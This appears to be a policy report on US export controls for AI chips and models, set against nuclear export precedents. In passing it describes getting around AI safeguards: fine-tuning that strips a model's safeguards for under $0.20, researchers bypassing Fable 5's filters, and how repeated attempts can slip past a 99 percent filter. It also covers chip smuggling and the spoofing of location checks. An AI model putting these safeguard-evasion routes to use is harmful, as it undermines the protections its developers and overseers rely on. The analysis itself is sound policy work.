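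Congress gave the Commerce Department broad authority over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department did not have to propose the July chip rule in advance or invite comments, and the rule took effect four days before its official publication. Congress had several months to review the nuclear agreement, but the chip rule had no review period in which the administration had to defend its judgment before the UAE benefited. Members of Congress can still criticize the rule or pass a law to change it. When deciding whether to add a company to the list, officials consider national security, foreign policy and the company's record of compliance, but the department sets no fixed minimum.

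The lack of a binding agreement also gives Washington flexibility. BIS put its limit on Chinese customers into effect the day it published it and invited comments afterward, whereas amending a 123 agreement would have required the UAE's consent. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower export status. But a later administration could remove the controls just as quickly. The UAE cannot rely on the arrangement either, because its access to chips depends on a regulation that Washington can rewrite alone. When the United States changed its nuclear terms in 1978, India could at least point to a signed agreement on fuel deliveries.

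BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. The officer can help find smugglers and false buyers, but has much less access than IAEA inspectors have at Barakah. The published terms do not guarantee that an American official could enter a G42 data center, count its chips or see who is using them.

### Whether the UAE has earned an exception

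The two governments argue that a close partner with a good record should not need a license for each purchase. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran), its export controls, and its commitment to prevent diversion. The embassy adds that Emirati investors own GlobalFoundries, which has made classified chips for the American government for more than 15 years, and that American customs officers work in Abu Dhabi.

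American companies also benefit. Freifeld wrote in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) that the change would create revenue opportunities, especially for technology firms. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States needs computing partners abroad to outscale China, and that the Gulf is the main place to find them. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the upgrade would strengthen AI security, as Combs reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

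These are good reasons to expect cooperation, but they don't explain why the security and reporting conditions had to be removed. The US nuclear agreement with the UAE includes inspections and consent rights even though American officials had no particular suspicion of the country. A military partner's interests may also differ from Washington's on China. The UAE's help against Iran is therefore weak evidence about how closely G42 will watch its Chinese customers.

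Critics say the United States received little in return. Just Security argues that the UAE made no apparent new security commitments and offered no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. American officials lost visibility and legal authority, which could make it harder to protect AI models in the Gulf from theft. In July, the UAE only reaffirmed an investment commitment it had made in May 2025. Saudi Arabia and Israel may now ask for the same treatment, much as the UAE can ask for Saudi Arabia's looser nuclear terms.

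Some critics also suspect a conflict of interest. In the July rule, BIS said it intended to look favorably on chip license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. Just Security also reports that the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company before the Commerce Department approved the November 2025 licenses. Trump's family had started that company with the family of his Middle East envoy. Neither account proves that these deals influenced export decisions. Without published license conditions, outsiders also cannot check whether the terms were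 as strict as security required.

The critics are right that the July rule gave up oversight before securing something comparable in return. But the loss is smaller than it first appeared, because the November rule limits Chinese access and G42's approval is temporary. If American investors take control of G42, Washington will also have more legal authority over the company. Officials still have leverage to ask for published security standards and inspections before they extend the approval, but only over future purchases. G42 can keep using any chips it receives before April 6, 2027, and the UAE government's own approval has no expiry date.

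## Which nuclear export terms could work for AI chips

The published terms for American chips in the UAE do not include the inspection and return rights in the country's nuclear agreement with the United States. Since at least 2024, researchers have proposed nuclear-style terms for chips. They assume that chips can be to AI what highly enriched uranium and plutonium are to nuclear weapons, the one ingredient that a government must have and suppliers can refuse to sell.

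### Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate the most advanced AI systems at home to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with AI help. They would also share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut the agreement. A country that broke the rules could lose access to members' chips and cloud computing. O'Keefe compares this power to exclude with the role of highly enriched uranium in nuclear controls.

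The benefit-sharing resembles Atoms for Peace, and O'Keefe recognizes its main danger. A country could accept chips or model weights, leave the agreement and keep them, much as Iran kept its American reactor and fuel. Subsidized access to a model that runs in American data centers, another benefit O'Keefe suggests, carries less of this risk because the supplier can end that access at any time.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would certify that a country properly regulates the training of the largest models. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without that certificate could not import advanced chips. Belfield would start with a unique ID for every chip and a central registry. Governments would then add a documented chain of custody with random audits, and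 later security features on the chips themselves.

### Can suppliers keep chips from anyone?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that suppliers can withhold as they withhold bomb material. The essay accepts that chips come closest. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have moved many Nvidia chips to China despite tight controls, and Chinese manufacturers have a strong incentive to catch up. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. An export cartel works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere, and the essay concludes that chips do not meet this condition.

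Belfield had made the opposite comparison nine months earlier. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. This suggests that chip suppliers are starting from a stronger position than nuclear suppliers did, though it does not show that the concentration will last.

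The essay also makes bomb material sound easier to withhold than it is. It describes nuclear technology as dependent on scarce raw materials found in few places, but many countries have uranium ore, and one bomb takes only about 6 tonnes of natural uranium. Suppliers tried to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology, but Pakistan and Iran obtained centrifuges anyway. Nuclear export controls were still useful because they made weapons programs slower and more expensive. AI Frontiers accepts that chip controls can also slow the technology's spread, but warns against expecting them to stop it.

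The essay also argues that a country's first bomb changes its position immediately, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This is a good reason not to copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it also makes leaks of chips less serious than leaks of nuclear material. A government may be able to build a bomb with 8 kilograms of missing plutonium, but if 1,000 chips out of a million go missing, the controls have still kept the other 999,000 from smugglers.

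The argument about algorithms is harder to answer. Belfield concedes that the case for the proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train large models on scattered chips. A government that copies the weights of a finished model also avoids the cost of training one.

### A significant quantity of chips

For chips, the equivalent of a significant quantity would be the number that a developer needs to train a model of a certain size in a reasonable time. Belfield notes that 10²⁶ operations had become a common threshold for extra regulatory scrutiny. Training time is

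days = operations needed ÷ (chips × speed × utilization × 86,400).

Speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, utilization is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, 32,000 of them need

10²⁶ ÷ (32,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 86,400) ≈ 90 days.

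By this measure, G42's license for 35,000 GB300 chips covered more than one significant quantity, since even 35,000 of the slower H100s would need only 83 days.

The plutonium figure can stay at 8 kilograms for decades because it depends on physics, whereas the chip figure depends on the state of the technology. The table shows how the chip figure would change in a hypothetical case where chips become four times as fast and better algorithms cut the operations needed for an equally capable model to a quarter.

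| Case | Operations needed | Operations per second per chip | Time available | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 90 days | 32,000 |
| Faster chips | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 90 days | 8,000 |
| Better algorithms | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 90 days | 8,000 |
| Both | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 90 days | 2,000 |
| Both, and the developer can wait | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1 year | 500 |

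Governments therefore have to decide what they want to limit. If they want to oversee the largest training runs, the threshold can rise over time. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030, which would take about 64 million H100s running for 90 days. Very few buyers could afford that many chips, and none could easily hide them. If governments instead want to stop a specific dangerous capability from spreading, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and eventually it would cover purchases by ordinary companies and universities.

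The American rule of November 2026 on Chinese customers avoids part of this problem because it limits total processing performance instead of the number of chips, so customers can buy fewer chips if the chips are faster. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. With the better algorithms in the table, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 2.6 years.

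### Accounting, location checks and inspection

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, and inspectors can use the same kind of random sampling that they use for nuclear material. If the owner of a data center with 35,000 chips has secretly sold 1,000 of them, inspectors who check for about 105 randomly chosen chips have a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. Inspectors need a reliable registry and a way to confirm that each chip is genuine.

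Chips are also easy to move, so inspectors need to know where they are between visits. In location verification, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply, making the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server there. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer near the server could reply in its place.

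The method gives only a rough location. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* estimates the uncertainty at tens to hundreds of miles. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimates the best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Officials could usually tell whether a chip was in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centers in the same city it was in.

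An owner can also take a chip offline. Burga argues that location checks would still help enforcement, because officials could focus on the chips that had stopped confirming their location. Faking a location for many chips at once would be much harder. But Burga advises against relying on such features in chips sold to China or Russia, since a determined government might defeat them.

Location verification is the most mature of the proposed hardware checks. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated it on H100s. Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses signal delays and data from servers to assess whether chips are where they should be. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. By comparison, the planned campus in Abu Dhabi alone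 could hold 1.75 million.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia was apparently more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, who has designed computer chips, recalled that Nvidia's staff had responded, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*).

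Inspectors would still have to visit data centers, since a location signal does not show who controls a chip or whether someone has tampered with it. The visits should come at short notice. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) points out that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand, and that Iraq moved such equipment even while inspectors waited at the gate.

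No international agency inspects chips, and BIS, which enforces American export controls, has few staff available to do it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says it is almost impossible for BIS to stop smuggling with its current resources. Staffing may therefore limit chip inspections more than technology does.

### Resale, remote use and smuggling

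American export rules already restrict resale to other countries, as nuclear consent rights do, but the restriction is hard to enforce. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes prosecutions filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Prosecutors have charged eleven people, and two have pleaded guilty. In these cases, a front company bought the chips legally from an American supplier, the paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent the shipment on to China.

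In October 2026, the US Department of Justice announced the indictment of a California technology company's owner for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over a scheme involving 130 servers with Nvidia's advanced B300 chips. They called a senior Nvidia manager its "central figure" (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026).

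Burga's figures imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, so $974 million would buy about 39,000 of them, more than the 32,000 needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations. The actual number was probably lower because the money also paid for complete servers and more expensive chips, but the total includes only the smuggling that prosecutors found. The chips may also have gone to many separate customers. AI Frontiers is therefore right that chips leak in significant numbers, but a developer that depends on front companies presumably pays more, waits longer and cannot count on the next delivery.

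Limits on each buyer are easy to evade when companies are cheap to set up. Under the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, a company in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license, so nineteen front companies could have bought 32,300. Burga proposed lowering the limit to 200 in countries where diversion was more likely, but keeping 1,700 for chips with certified security features. A smuggler who wanted 32,000 chips without those features would then have needed about 160 front companies, and chip manufacturers would have had a commercial reason to develop chips with them.

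Location checks would help against smugglers who move chips to China, but not against Chinese customers who use chips remotely. Nuclear suppliers never had this problem, since a government cannot make a bomb with uranium that stays in another country. For chips, the consent term has to cover who uses them as well as who owns them, as the November rule now does for Chinese companies.

The operator of a data center usually knows its customers better than any outsider. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and each customer's computing needs before it allocates chips. The lists could expose suspicious customers, but Nvidia earns money from the same sales, so a government would need the right to check the lists itself and to find out who owns the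 companies on them.

### What "peaceful use" would mean

A promise of peaceful use is the hardest nuclear term to apply to chips. O'Keefe concedes that chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A hospital, a film studio and a weapons laboratory could all use the same model of chip, so an inspector could not tell from the equipment which kind of user had it.

A narrower promise would be easier to enforce and could avoid a dispute over wording like the one after India's 1974 test. Belfield suggests that companies notify their government before very large training runs and eventually submit a risk assessment or obtain approval. An export agreement could require the buyer's government to apply such a rule to any data center that uses imported chips.

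Inspectors could check compliance through usage metering, in which chips or data centers record how much computing they do. Belfield describes one proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve its puzzle in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which keeps the owner's data private but means that a drug company's training run could look much like a weapons laboratory's.

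Suppliers could also limit what the chips can do. Burga suggests selling them in fixed sets or restricting how fast they exchange data with other chips. A buyer could then run finished models but would struggle to combine thousands of chips to train a large one. Like the 20 percent enrichment limit of 1955, these limits would give some protection even against a dishonest buyer. They would not prevent misuse of existing models.

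These methods are much less mature than location verification. Burga's draft rule would accept location checks 60 days after publication and performance limits after ten months, but Burga warns that some mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure. O'Keefe also questions how well they would resist a government with money and expertise.

### Returns, expiring licenses and future supply

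A supplier could take back chips more easily than a reactor, since workers can unplug chips and fly them out. But whoever holds the chips would still have to cooperate, and chips become outdated within years. If two governments argued over a breach for three years, the chips might be of little use by the time the supplier got them back.

With expiring licenses, a supplier would not need to recover its chips. Each chip would run only with a digital permit that the supplier renewed every few months. If the supplier stopped renewing the permit, the chip would shut down or slow down wherever it was. Nuclear suppliers never had that kind of control over reactors they had delivered. Reuters reported that Foster's original plan for chip legislation included a version of this system, in which chips without a valid export license would not start up.

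Buyers have good reasons to object to chips that the supplier can disable. Washington could shut down the computers that a country's banks and hospitals depend on because of an unrelated political dispute, and a hacker who stole the supplier's keys might be able to do the same. American politicians share some of these concerns. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. Expiring licenses may also need much more research.

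Suppliers can get much of the same control by keeping the chips in their own data centers and selling access over the internet. This is similar to the fuel leases of the 1950s, except that the supplier can end the arrangement on its own. The drawback is that buyers remain dependent on the supplier.

The prospect of future shipments gives a chip supplier leverage over buyers, as it did for suppliers of reactor fuel to Taiwan and South Korea, but the leverage works more slowly. A reactor stops when its fuel runs out, whereas chips keep working after a cutoff and gradually fall behind. If the best new chips doubled in speed every two years, then four years after its last delivery a buyer's chips would be a quarter as fast as the newest ones. That would be a serious problem for a company competing to train the best models, but it would matter much less to a government that only wanted to keep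 running a model it already had.

This leverage also depends on other suppliers, as it did when France offered South Korea a reprocessing plant. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. An agreement among them could begin as a coordinating group like COCOM, through which Western governments aligned their export controls during the Cold War. China is trying to build a chip industry that does not depend on these countries. Burga warns that broad American bans help that effort by encouraging foreign companies to design American parts out of their products. Conditions on sales have the same drawback if buyers find them too burdensome, though probably to a lesser degree.

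### The chip-security bills in Congress

U.S. law does not yet require any of these hardware checks, but Congress is close to changing that. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use a "chip security mechanism" that can help show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

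The bill leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. Location signals would qualify, but so would periodic audits or a statement from the company, which would be little better than the "self-inspection" that Canada accepted from India in 1960. Rehman adds that the department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. This record could become the registry that Belfield proposes as a first step.

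The House committee also gave the department more time, extending the deadline for requiring basic mechanisms from 180 days in the original May 2025 bill to a year. The department would have two years to assess more advanced features and up to another two to require them. Rehman calculates that these features might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill passes, when many of the chips on sale today will be out of date. The department could act before these deadlines.

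The May 2025 text of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) presents these mechanisms partly as a benefit to buyers, because if officials could detect smuggling more easily, they could relax other controls and approve larger shipments to partner countries. Atoms for Peace similarly offered access in exchange for oversight. The UAE already has easier access to chips, so the United States has less to offer it in return for accepting these mechanisms.

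In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defense bill, and the Chinese government denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave negotiators the last approval they needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

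Of the other two bills, the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and give allied governments 150 days to align their controls. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced-chip sales, a shorter version of its 90-day review of nuclear agreements. Approved buyers in the UAE would presumably avoid this review because they no longer need licenses.

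The defense bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

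## Which nuclear export terms could work for AI models

Even if suppliers could track every exported chip, they would control only the machines that run AI models. The models are exports too, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. The terms a supplier can enforce depend mainly on whether the buyer receives the model's weights.

### Three ways to export a model

Developers commonly sell access to a model over the internet, answering customers' requests on their own computers and keeping the weights there. The closest nuclear counterpart is the leased fuel of the 1950s, since the benefit ends unless the supplier keeps providing it. But a reactor operator has the fuel and can refuse to return it, as Iran did, while a customer who loses access to a hosted model keeps only the answers. Those answers can help train a rival model, somewhat as plutonium from used fuel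 can be used in weapons, and the supplier has no practical way to get them back.

A developer can also put the weights in a data center abroad and run the model there under its own control. This resembles the black-box enrichment plant that the United States might build in Saudi Arabia, because the host gets the output without the technology. The United States would know if Saudi Arabia seized the plant, but an intruder can copy weights and leave the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, copying it would take

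8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. On the other hand, a developer can encrypt weights and keep the key at home, and centrifuges offer no equivalent protection.

Finally, a developer can give the weights to a customer or publish them for anyone to download. This is like transferring know-how, as the United States did when it released reprocessing chemistry in 1955. The supplier cannot take back either one, but published weights can be used sooner. A government that read the 1955 papers still had to build a shielded plant and obtain used fuel, whereas someone who downloads weights needs only computers to run them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Sastry and colleagues, who found no direct nuclear parallel for this risk.

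The table applies the main nuclear terms to each form of export.

| Nuclear term | Access over the internet | Weights hosted abroad | Weights handed over or published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping supply | Works at once | Works at once if the developer controls the keys | Affects only later versions |
| Right of return | Unnecessary | The developer can erase its copy but cannot prove that no other exists | Little value with one customer, none after publication |
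| Ban on retransfer | The developer can close accounts that resell access | Enforceable while the weights stay secret | A contract can forbid it, but breaches are hard to detect |
| Ban on military use | The developer can check usage records | The developer can check them if the host allows it | Depends on the customer's promise |

### How Washington withdrew two models in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models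 for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

No nuclear supplier has had such a fast remedy. The dispute over fuel for India's Tarapur power station lasted about four years after Congress changed the law, and the reactors kept running. The order also gave Washington bargaining power. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards. Some of these commitments continued work the company was already doing.

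The same speed makes American models risky to depend on. The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. That is a much broader test than whether the company had fixed a security flaw. A 123 agreement at least specifies when the United States may end cooperation, but a foreign hospital using Fable could not have known what would lead to another order.

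The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one as broad as this directive. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad.

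A supplier can be more selective if it approves customers beforehand. Steptoe reported that OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 organizations that the White House had approved. The list of these organizations was secret and others could not apply to join it, unlike the list of approved chip buyers in the UAE.

### Return, resale and military use

A country that sends back 10 kilograms of uranium no longer has it, and the supplier can weigh what arrives, but a customer who returns or deletes a model file may have kept a copy. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so inspectors could not expect to find every copy, even with the access the Additional Protocol gives them. A supplier could still ask for the servers back, but this would only help if the weights on them had never leaked.

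A ban on passing weights to others has the same weakness, since a customer can share a copy and still show inspectors the original. Developers can put hidden marks in a model or its output. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that these marks help identify the source of a leak afterward but cannot prevent misuse. They would be a weaker deterrent to a government than to a company that fears a lawsuit.

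The ban would also have to cover modified versions. Customers might fine-tune a model, or train it further on new examples, to teach it a local language or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Nuclear agreements deal with a similar problem by extending the supplier's rights to plutonium made in its fuel. An AI agreement could likewise cover every model derived from the supplier's weights. But inspectors can use a reactor's operating records to estimate how much plutonium it has made, whereas a customer could deny that its model was derived from the supplier's.

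A general ban on military use would be hard to apply, because an army might use the same model for payroll and for choosing targets. A list of forbidden uses, such as developing biological weapons or attacking power grids, would be clearer than a promise of peaceful use. The developer of a hosted model could check its records for these uses, but a customer with the weights could run the model on an isolated computer and keep no records.

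### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

The United States has tried once to regulate exports of model weights in general. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which also limited chip exports, created a control category, 4E091, for the most advanced models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the category covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the rule affected no existing model.

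The rule did not restrict access to models over the internet, and it exempted the publication of weights. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries could store weights in most other countries if the data center met security standards. Companies based elsewhere needed a license to receive weights, which BIS expected to refuse.

In the text of the rule, BIS (2025) required data centers to store the weights on devices that no other organization used, keep usage logs, vet staff and guard against tampering. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract the whole model within six months, the connection had to be a narrow one, built for a purpose such as answering questions. For a 1-terabyte model, that threshold is

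10¹² bytes ÷ (182.5 days × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second,

which is about 10,000 words of English text per second. A busy service could exceed that rate through ordinary answers, so operators would have had to check what was leaving as well as how much.

Modified models had a separate threshold. A company that secretly improved an open-weight model would have needed a license to export the result if the added training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. For an open model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would have been 5 × 10²⁵ more. The rule would have covered major improvements but not the removal of safeguards, which takes very little computing. Gomes cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20.

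The exemption for open weights also reduced what the rule could control. BIS could not sensibly restrict an American model if buyers could download an equally good one, so the rule exempted closed models that needed no more training than it took to match the best open model. Each release of a stronger open model, including a Chinese one, would therefore have raised the threshold.

Companies did not have to comply with the 2025 rule until May 15, 2025, and that month BIS announced that it would not enforce it. A November 2026 rule formally removed the category for model weights, Morrison Foerster reports. The conditions were therefore never tried. In June 2026 the government instead restricted access to models over the internet, the only commercial form of export that the 2025 rule had left unrestricted.

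Encryption could strengthen the security standards for weights hosted abroad. In confidential computing, a processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the data center's staff cannot read. The developer sends the key only after the processor provides a signed report showing that its software has not been changed. If the host government seizes the building, the developer can stop supplying keys, leaving the government with a file it cannot read. This protection depends on the processor having no flaw that an expert could exploit, and a government that seized the hardware would have plenty of time to look for one.

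Suppliers can use logs to investigate misuse by approved customers. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around its safeguards, and acknowledges that this policy has downsides for its relations with customers. A foreign ministry might not let an American company store its requests.

### No "weapons-grade" level for AI

Nuclear suppliers share technology for some uses and restrict it for others, with enrichment levels and quantities of plutonium as rough boundaries. Hatz and a co-author object that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" level to serve as such a boundary, and that verifying the safety of advanced AI is very difficult. The 10²⁶ threshold was only a rough substitute because it measured the computing used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities.

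Hatz and a co-author suggest limits based on tested capabilities. One version is an "if-then commitment," which Holden Karnofsky explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. It requires a developer to have certain protections in place if its model has a certain dangerous capability. As an export term, this could allow a developer to sell weights freely until tests showed, for example, that the model could carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. After that, the developer could offer the model only over the internet to approved customers, and would have to keep usage records. The supplier would not have to guess how a buyer intended to use an ordinary model.

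Such a limit would depend on tests that governments trust. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that even the most powerful models could not yet pose catastrophic risks. By April 2026 Anthropic had restricted public access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. Testers can measure this skill fairly directly by giving a model software to attack.

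It is harder to test whether a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, because researchers cannot ask novices to build one. The Bulletin cites an industry report that several developers had added restrictions because they "could not rule out" that their models would help a novice. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but a buyer could reasonably dispute an export ban based on it, because the developers had not shown that the models would provide such help.

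The order against Fable suggests that governments would also need to compare a model with the available alternatives before applying a limit. The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic then tested several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, although it reports that government testers also judged its safeguards to be very strong. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the government withdrew a model over something that buyers could already do with others. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for safeguard bypasses that would include such a comparison, but companies and governments have not yet agreed on a standard.

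Tests can also miss rare failures. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If 1 percent of attempts got through, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that the answers in those cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and a provider could notice the repeated attempts. Neither safeguard would help after someone had downloaded the weights and removed the filter. Before a developer releases weights, testers therefore need to measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

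Current evaluations could support limits on skills that testers can measure directly, such as finding software flaws, if governments agree on the tests in advance. Evaluations for biological weapons can justify precautions but are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between a supplier and a buyer.

### What the nuclear analogy can contribute

Critics who reject nuclear precedents for AI cite many differences, including that AI has no equivalent of a weapons-grade level. AI Frontiers warns that the analogy raises false hopes of controlling the spread of AI models. In a review of 43 works on lessons from nuclear history, Hatz accepts most of the differences but finds that researchers use the comparison for more than copying institutions.

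The review identifies three uses of nuclear history. That history provides concepts, such as deterrence, for analyzing competition between states. It also provides warnings, some of them about policies that worked for nuclear technology but would fail for AI. And it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control.

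Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the American control plan of 1946 because it appeared to preserve American dominance. Buyers may see conditions on AI models the same way. Hickey draws on a Cold War missile treaty to argue that inspectors need a technical way to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones. No such method exists for a general-purpose model that a customer has fine-tuned in private.

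The analogy cannot show that a nuclear export term will work for AI, because the nuclear age happened only once and cannot be rerun with different policies. Hatz selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations and excluded those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so the sample probably favors researchers who find the comparison useful.

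### Chinese open-weight models

Buyers who dislike the conditions on an American model may be able to download a Chinese one. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reported that a Chinese model matched a leading American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks just as the controls on Fable ended. A supplier can withhold only the advantage its model has over the best alternative. If open models are six months behind, a customer who loses access falls back about six months. That could be serious for a bank facing new cyberattacks, but it would hardly affect a ministry that uses AI to translate documents.

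Nuclear suppliers also faced competitors, but a rival's reactor took years to build, and the rival's government could still cancel the sale. France, for example, withheld its reprocessing plant from South Korea. A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), and other governments have no delivery to stop.

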